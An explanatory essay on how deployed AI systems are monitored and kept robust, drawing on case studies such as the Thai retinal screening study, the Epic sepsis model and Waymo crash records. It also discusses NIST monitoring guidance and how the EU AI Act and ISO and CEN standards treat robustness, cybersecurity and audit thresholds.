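A company can run a new version of a system silently, so that it receives real inputs but nobody sees or acts on its outputs. This shows how often the old and new versions disagree on the same cases, and people can then label those cases. It can't show how users would react. Agents are harder to run silently, because an agent's next step may depend on the reply to an email that the silent version never sent.

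In a canary release, a small share of users get the new version first. In an A/B test, the company assigns users to the two versions at random and compares the results over the same period, so a change in the season or the news affects both groups alike.

Suppose a service handles a million requests a day and sends 1% of them, or 10,000, to the new version. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 requests would happen about 10 times on the first day instead of 1,000 times, and engineers would probably notice it. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 requests would happen on average once every ten days, so a two-day trial would probably miss it. The first users must also resemble the rest, because a trial among employees in one country may not reveal problems with another language.

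### Retinal screening in Thailand

Field studies can find problems that an accuracy score leaves out. Google developed a system that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses who used it in 11 Thai clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*. The visits took place over eight months (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*).

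The system was more than 90% accurate in the laboratory, and its designers had set it to reject poor-quality photographs. Nurses in the clinics photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. Slow internet connections caused further delays. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours.

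Freiesleben and Grote cite this case as an example of natural distribution shift. That description fits the rejected images but not the slow connections, which made the system less useful without affecting the model. The researchers changed the procedure instead of the model, having eye specialists review each rejected image with the patient's records before deciding whether the patient had to travel.

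The system's diagnoses were good in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022), which followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai clinics. As a safety measure, a retina specialist also checked every image. The system detected 91.4% of cases that threatened the patient's sight, compared with 84.8% for the specialists, and both cleared about 95% of the other patients. In total, 31.5% of patients received a referral, for reasons including disease, poor eyesight and ungradable images.

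### A sepsis model in US hospitals

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can damage the organs and kill. In 2018, Epic Systems, a maker of medical records software, released a model that predicts sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles et al., 2021) tested the model on the records of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals. The patients had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these stays. The model calculated a score every 15 minutes, and the researchers counted a score of 6 or more as an alert.

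The model missed 1,709 sepsis cases (67%), although it raised alerts in 18% of all hospital stays. Only about one alert in eight was correct. The model caught just 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated with antibiotics in time. Its AUC was 0.63, where random guessing gives 0.5. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the company disputed the study.

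Epic and the Michigan team defined sepsis differently, so this gap does not measure distribution shift. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that definition by detecting that doctors already suspect sepsis. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and excluded alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that its definition was of little clinical use.

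Later work supported this explanation. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* (2024) reports that the model did no better than chance when researchers used only data from before patients had received tests or treatment. The university's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study in which the model also did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests of the model.

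Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, studied 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems that had switched to it. The old version kept running silently, so the researchers could compare both on the same patients:

| | Old version | New version |
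|---|---|---|
| AUC, lowest to highest of the four systems | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients with sepsis, when the cut-off catches 60% of cases | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The new version was better at every site. Tuning on local records may have contributed, but Epic had also changed the type of model and fixed other problems, and the researchers could not test the new version without tuning.

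Hospitals still differed widely. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan would need to alert at a score of 14, while another system could wait for a score of 37. A hospital that copied another's cut-off might miss far more cases than it expected. Staff would also have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within the next 12 hours. At Michigan, the researchers had to exclude 30% of the sepsis cases because the patients met the criteria in their first hour without a blood count, which the model needs for a reliable score that early.

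The new alerts may have affected the labels used to judge them. The study counted an infection only if doctors had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, and an alert might prompt them to do both. This would make the model look more accurate. The rate of sepsis was similar before and after the switch, which suggests that the effect was small. Running both versions silently would have avoided the problem, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

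In August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, according to Epic, and more than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

### Chatbots with real users

Standard medical questions don't test how well a chatbot works when its users decide what to tell it. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that chatbots in one study identified medical problems with 95% accuracy in the laboratory but did worse than a Google search when volunteers asked the questions. For the study, Andrew Bean and others, mostly at Oxford, gave 1,298 people in Britain written descriptions of medical situations and randomly assigned them to use one of three chatbots or any source they liked. Those given a chatbot named a relevant condition in fewer than 35% of cases and chose the right course of action, such as calling an ambulance, in fewer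 than 45%.

Simulated patients did not predict these failures, so developers can't assume that language models playing users will behave like real ones. But the study was an experiment with invented illnesses, and its models, including GPT-4o, are old by late-2026 standards. A company could check whether newer chatbots have the same problem by asking a random sample of users what they did after their conversations and, with their consent, having doctors review those conversations.

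### Incident and driving records

Incident reports can reveal failures that nobody thought to measure, but they rarely show how common a failure is. Twenty reports might come from 1,000 users or from 100 million. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* by Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes that each public database of AI incidents uses its own criteria, that companies have little incentive to report, and that many of the known incidents are ones that attracted news coverage.

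Better data exist for driverless cars because companies count the miles as well as the crashes. In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues compared crashes over 56.7 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless taxis with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury and 92% fewer that injured a pedestrian. The comparison depends on how the researchers, all of whom worked for Waymo, matched roads and estimated unreported human crashes.

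A good average over millions of miles applies only to the conditions in which the cars drove. They drove in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, so their record is not evidence that they can handle regular snow. The record is also too short to compare deaths. American roads average about 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, or fewer than one over the 56.7 million miles the cars drove.

Crash rates can also miss dangerous behaviour that has not yet hurt anyone. In late 2025 the Austin school district reported about 20 cases in which Waymo cars illegally passed stopped school buses. Several occurred after Waymo updated its software to prevent this, and the company then issued a recall to change the software again.

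### Repair, retraining and abstention

Measured accuracy can fall for several reasons. The patients may have changed, a data connection may have broken, the supplier may have updated the model, or the people who label cases may have adopted a new definition. Engineers can distinguish between some of these explanations by running the old model on the new data, running the new model on the old data, and having the same radiologists label images from both periods without knowing which period each image came from.

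The size of a fault does not reliably indicate how much it will harm a model. Leest and colleagues note that losing a whole group of columns may have little effect, while a short delay in updating one feature may do serious damage.

Retraining helps when the relation between inputs and labels has really changed and there are enough correct new labels. The classifier that labels every faint shadow as pneumonia might need only a few hundred recent images with faint shadows to learn that most now have another cause. If the software has recorded active users as inactive, the engineers should repair the connection instead. Retraining would fit the model to the faulty data, and its predictions could become worse after the repair. Retraining is also risky when the labels depend on the model's own alerts, since the new model may learn to miss the same cases as the old one.

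Abstaining means passing doubtful cases to a person. Suppose a classifier is right about 800 of 1,000 images, and 150 of its 200 errors are among the 250 images on which it is least confident. If it abstains on those 250, it is right about 700 of the other 750, or 93%. Abstaining helps only if the errors are concentrated where confidence is low and someone has time to review the 250 images. In Thailand, about 200 retina specialists served 4.5 million people with diabetes, so every unnecessary rejection took up scarce specialist time.

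### Guidance on monitoring

NIST's 2026 report, by Rao and colleagues, shows that monitoring of systems in use is still an unsettled practice. It draws on 87 papers and on three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It divides monitoring into six categories: whether the system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure is dependable, how people interact with it, security, compliance with rules, and large-scale effects on society. Most concerns about ordinary change fall in the first category, although the Thai clinics' slow connections would belong in the second and the volunteers' trouble with chatbots in the third.

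The report lists problems but doesn't give a procedure to follow. Participants repeatedly asked for standards and said it was often unclear what to measure or what to do after an alarm. They also had trouble keeping up with rapid updates from suppliers. User feedback can't easily replace labels, because most people ignore pop-up surveys and those who respond tend to be unhappy. Detailed logs would help explain failures, but they may contain private information that a company can't legally share.

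The gaps that Rao and colleagues list include how to set a baseline and decide how large a deviation should trigger action. Simple arithmetic can help. Suppose a hospital expects 94% accuracy and labels 200 random images each month. If it investigates whenever the result is below 93%, chance alone will trigger an investigation about one month in five. With a threshold of 90%, false alarms would occur about once in 100 months, and a real fall to 80% would almost certainly show up in the first month. A fall to 92% could go unnoticed for many months, so a hospital that wants to detect a 2-point fall sooner has to label more images or combine several months' results.

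## How law and standards divide robustness from security

In the European Union, the cause of an AI system's failure helps determine which legal duty applies. Most duties in the EU's AI Act of 2024 apply to high-risk systems, which include many used in health care, hiring and policing. Article 15 requires these systems to have appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. If a supplier breaches its duties, regulators can fine it up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as Owotogbe and colleagues note in their study of robustness audits.

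Paragraph 4 of the article requires a system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether they arise in the system or its surroundings. Suppliers may use backups and fail-safe plans to achieve this. If the system continues to learn in use, suppliers must also limit the risk that its biased outputs become its future inputs. This could happen if the pneumonia classifier learned only from cases that doctors had checked because it raised an alarm.

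Paragraph 5 covers attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its weaknesses. The attacks it lists include poisoned training data and inputs designed to make the model fail. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) matches paragraph 4 to non-adversarial robustness and paragraph 5 to adversarial robustness.

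The classifier's reliance on the corner mark could therefore fall under either paragraph. Paragraph 4 covers the failure at the second hospital, and paragraph 5 covers a patient's fake mark. Cropping the corners off every image would help with both problems, but each needs its own test.

### Intent, strength and scope in Article 15

Nolte and colleagues criticise the split because an older EU law, the Cybersecurity Act, defines a threat as any event that could damage or disrupt a computer system, whether or not it was intended. A flooded server room counts as a threat under that law, as does a break-in, but under the AI Act the flood belongs with robustness. A company whose security team uses the older definition and whose AI team uses the newer one could do some work twice, or leave some undone because each team expects the other to do it.

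Sorting failures by the person responsible also leaves some cases hard to classify. A researcher who probes a hospital's system without permission is unauthorised but not malicious. An employee who relabels training images out of spite is malicious but may be neither unauthorised nor a third party. The loan applicant who moves debts between cards is allowed to do so and may mean no harm. Paragraph 4 might cover some of these cases, since the phrase "errors, faults and inconsistencies" is not expressly limited to accidents.

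Nolte and colleagues also point out that paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible", while paragraph 5 requires them only to be "resilient". Read literally, the duty is stricter for conditions such as fog than for attacks. A supplier may be unable to maximise the first kind of resilience without weakening the second, because adversarial training often makes image classifiers less accurate on unaltered images.

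Article 15 applies to systems, while most robustness research tests models. A model's RobustBench score is weak evidence of how robust a hospital's system is when a filter rejects strange images and a radiologist reads the rest. Good scores for individual models may also overstate the system's robustness. For example, a system might use three models in sequence and need all three to be right. If each is right 95% of the time under changed conditions and their errors are independent, the system is right only about 86% of the time.

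Nolte and colleagues also find that the Act does not require general-purpose models to be robust, although it requires cybersecurity for the most powerful ones. A company that builds a hiring system on another firm's language model is therefore responsible for the robustness of a component whose training and updates it does not control.

### The ISO and NIST definitions

International standards distinguish robustness from security differently. In the draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3, a standard on statistical tests of neural networks, ISO (2025) calls an AI system robust if it performs equally well "under any circumstances". NIST's voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) uses a weaker definition, which refers to "a variety of circumstances".

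| Document | What robustness covers | Are attacks included? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Errors, faults and inconsistencies | No, they come under cybersecurity |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3, draft | Any circumstances | Yes, explicitly |
| ISO/IEC 25059, on AI quality | Unseen, biased, adversarial or invalid data, interference and surroundings | Yes, explicitly |
| NIST framework | A variety of circumstances | The wording allows it, but the framework discusses attacks under "secure and resilient" |

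No system can perform equally well under all circumstances, so the ISO draft makes its definition usable by requiring an organisation to state the system's intended domain and the changes it should withstand. For a speech recogniser built for the German of Germany, background noise tests in-domain robustness and Austrian German tests out-of-domain robustness. A change in the mix of speakers also counts as out-of-domain. If the intended domain has equal numbers of men and women, a setting where 80% of speakers are men is a robustness concern even though it introduces no new kind of voice.

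The draft classes adversarial robustness as in-domain, alongside robustness to noise and rare words. A supplier that ran the draft's adversarial tests would produce a "robustness" report, but under EU law the results would be evidence about cybersecurity. The report would still be useful, but readers could not tell from its title which paragraph of Article 15 it supports.

### European standards for robustness and cybersecurity

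Article 15 contains no test methods or minimum scores. It leaves those to harmonised standards, which turn the law's requirements into technical specifications. Suppliers need not follow these standards, but once the EU has approved one and listed it in its Official Journal, regulators must presume that a system complying with it meets the corresponding requirement, unless they can show otherwise. The European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for separate specifications on robustness and cybersecurity.

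Robustness was originally going to share a document with accuracy. Two Serbian listings, ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229* and ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-2*, preserve the first plan for the prEN 18229 series. Later listings, including Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) and StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, show a different arrangement:

| Part of prEN 18229 | First plan | Plan in 2026 |
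|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | Logging |
| 2 | Accuracy and robustness | Transparency |
| 3 | | Human oversight |
| 4 | | Accuracy |
| 5 | | Robustness |

Part 5 is the furthest behind. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a page from the German standards body DIN, gives 4 August 2026 as the start of the robustness project and still listed no draft later that month. By then the draft on human oversight was already open for public comment, according to DIN (2026). The old numbering also causes confusion. DIN lists Part 2 as "Accuracy and robustness", but the summary under that title is about transparency. AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency, also uses the old title in its non-binding guide to robustness. A supplier that orders Part 2 for its robustness rules will probably receive a text about transparency.

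Work on security is much further along. The cybersecurity draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, went out for comment on 7 May 2026, with publication planned for 12 January 2027. It is meant to support paragraph 5 and covers only attacks specific to AI, leaving ordinary network security to other standards. The draft includes rules for adversarial testing and acceptance criteria. It does not guarantee protection against every attack. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, a supplier may use another but must justify the choice.

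The draft's definition of cybersecurity refers to "malicious" third parties, a word from the Act's preamble, while its introduction uses Article 15's word, "unauthorized". The draft also covers model flaws, which it describes as existing independently of any attack. A classifier's reliance on a corner mark might well be such a flaw, so the future robustness and cybersecurity standards could both apply to it.

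The law's duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The robustness standard may still be late. The cybersecurity draft's schedule allows about eight months from the start of the comment period to publication. At that pace, a robustness draft would have to go out for comment by late March 2027 to be published before the first deadline. The schedule for the logging draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, allows about twelve months, which would move that date to early December 2026. The Commission's review after publication takes more time.

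Under a temporary measure described in *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), CEN and CENELEC can save time by skipping the final vote on a draft standard that national members approve at the comment stage. Any comments are then left for the next version, so the first edition may contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out.

### The ISO/IEC 24029 series

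Suppliers that want guidance sooner can use the ISO/IEC 24029 series. Part 1 surveys methods for assessing neural networks, and Part 2, from 2023, covers formal methods, which prove that a network has some property. Part 3, on statistical methods, is still a draft, which the British standards body BSI issued for comment on 2 February 2026 (*BS ISO/IEC 24029-3 Artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2026). According to Tamponi and colleagues, only Part 1 had become a European document by late 2025, and the series does not cover AI systems that do not use neural networks.

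Part 3 would require organisations to test each kind of change separately where possible, and then test meaningful combinations. If a system continues to learn, they would have to test it on both its old and its new data to check whether it has forgotten earlier skills. While a system is in use, they would regularly collect fresh data and apply the same thresholds as before release.

An ISO standard does not automatically satisfy EU law. The Commission's example is ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management, whose aims and definitions differ from the AI Act's. The Commission therefore requested a separate European standard, which CEN and CENELEC had published by July 2026.

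### Requirements for robustness audits

Test results alone do not show whether a system meets the duties that apply to it. An auditor must also judge whether the tests were the right ones and whether the evidence is sufficient for the claim. To establish what a method for such audits should include, Owotogbe and colleagues screened 2,890 records and drew 43 requirements from the 74 papers they kept. They then asked 128 practitioners to rate the requirements, and 81.2% of the 5,504 ratings expressed agreement or strong agreement. The practitioners' comments led to a 44th requirement, on outside suppliers.

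An audit of this kind checks a specific robustness claim against the evidence, and what auditors can find depends on their access. Black-box access only lets them submit inputs and observe outputs, while white-box access also lets them examine the model's parameters and internal calculations. Access to documents, code and the developer's own test results may matter most for ordinary change. An auditor who tested the pneumonia classifier on images from the first hospital could easily miss the corner mark, but one who saw records showing that every training image came from that hospital would immediately ask whether the classifier works elsewhere.

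The high ratings show that practitioners find the list sensible, but nobody has yet tested whether auditors who follow it find more faults in real systems. The 44th requirement has no ratings because it came from the survey itself. The database searches also required words such as "developer" and "interview" or "survey", so they may have missed technical papers that didn't involve practitioners.

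### Pass marks in general standards

An audit needs a pass threshold, and the general standards leave the supplier to choose it. The ISO draft requires the supplier to set this threshold before the test, based on the task, the context and accepted good practice, but gives no numbers. The draft on risk management similarly requires suppliers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk, according to StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management (CEN/CENELEC JTC21)*.

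A single limit on lost accuracy would work badly for all AI systems. Suppose a standard allowed accuracy to fall by at most 3 points. A screening program examines 1,000 people at its first clinic, of whom 20 have the disease. It finds 18 of them and clears all the healthy people, for an accuracy of 99.8%. At a new clinic with the same number of healthy and sick people, it misses all 20 cases but still clears everyone who is healthy, so its accuracy is 98%. It would meet the standard even though it had become useless for screening. A film recommender that lost 4 points would fail, although its errors would do little harm.

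Tamponi and colleagues make the same point about what they call the "robustness of what". A video filter for children should let through only harmless videos, even if it also blocks many harmless ones. A shoplifting detector may be acceptable despite many false alarms if it catches most thieves. A general standard that set the same performance measure for both systems would protect the wrong property in one of them.

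A general standard could still set the procedure. The ISO draft's rule that thresholds be set before results are known prevents the most obvious abuse. A standard could also require suppliers to report the worst site as well as the average, and to collect enough data that the whole margin of error lies above the pass mark. None of this depends on the application. But a supplier could follow the whole procedure with a tolerance of 15 points, and the pneumonia classifier, which loses 14, would pass. If the law then presumed that the classifier met its requirements, that presumption would depend on a tolerance the supplier had chosen.

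### Standards for particular sectors

For this reason, Tamponi and colleagues want general standards to supply shared terms and principles, and more detailed standards to list the likely changes, tests and measures for each field. They say the choice of changes, or "robustness to what", depends on the use, the data and the type of model. They compare two medical studies to show how much the tests can differ. One trained a network to detect kidney cancer in tissue slides and tested it with six kinds of attack at three strengths each. The other trained a network on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, China, and tested it on American images.

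The researchers chose different tests for the two systems, but either system could need both kinds. Tissue slides also vary between hospitals, as they did for the tumour detector in *WILDS*, and someone could tamper with a chest X-ray. The example also raises a problem for sector-specific standards, because both systems detect disease in medical images and would probably fall under the same standard.

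The European Commission's Joint Research Centre prefers a small number of general standards, with sector rules only where strictly necessary. It also wants the general standards to be "sufficiently prescriptive and clear", which Tamponi and colleagues consider hardly feasible. The Commission's formal request to CEN and CENELEC is more flexible. It allows specifications for particular fields where relevant and asks for at least a range of technical options, with guidance on choosing among them.

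The Centre has practical reasons for caution. Experts who have not yet produced even one robustness standard would have to write many and keep them up to date. Developers could also train on the changes listed in a published test and neglect others. Tamponi and colleagues propose a repository of recommended methods that suppliers could add to between official revisions. This would help with outdated tests, but standards bodies would have to guard against suppliers proposing tests that their own products pass.

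Common pass marks are most useful where many suppliers sell systems for the same narrow task and failures cause serious harm. A standard for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays could require each product to detect a minimum share of pneumonia cases at every test hospital, and buyers could then compare products. For a general-purpose chatbot, nobody could list the relevant conditions, let alone agree on one score. Aviation's target for catastrophic errors shows that a sector can agree on a strict number, even one that testing alone can't confirm.
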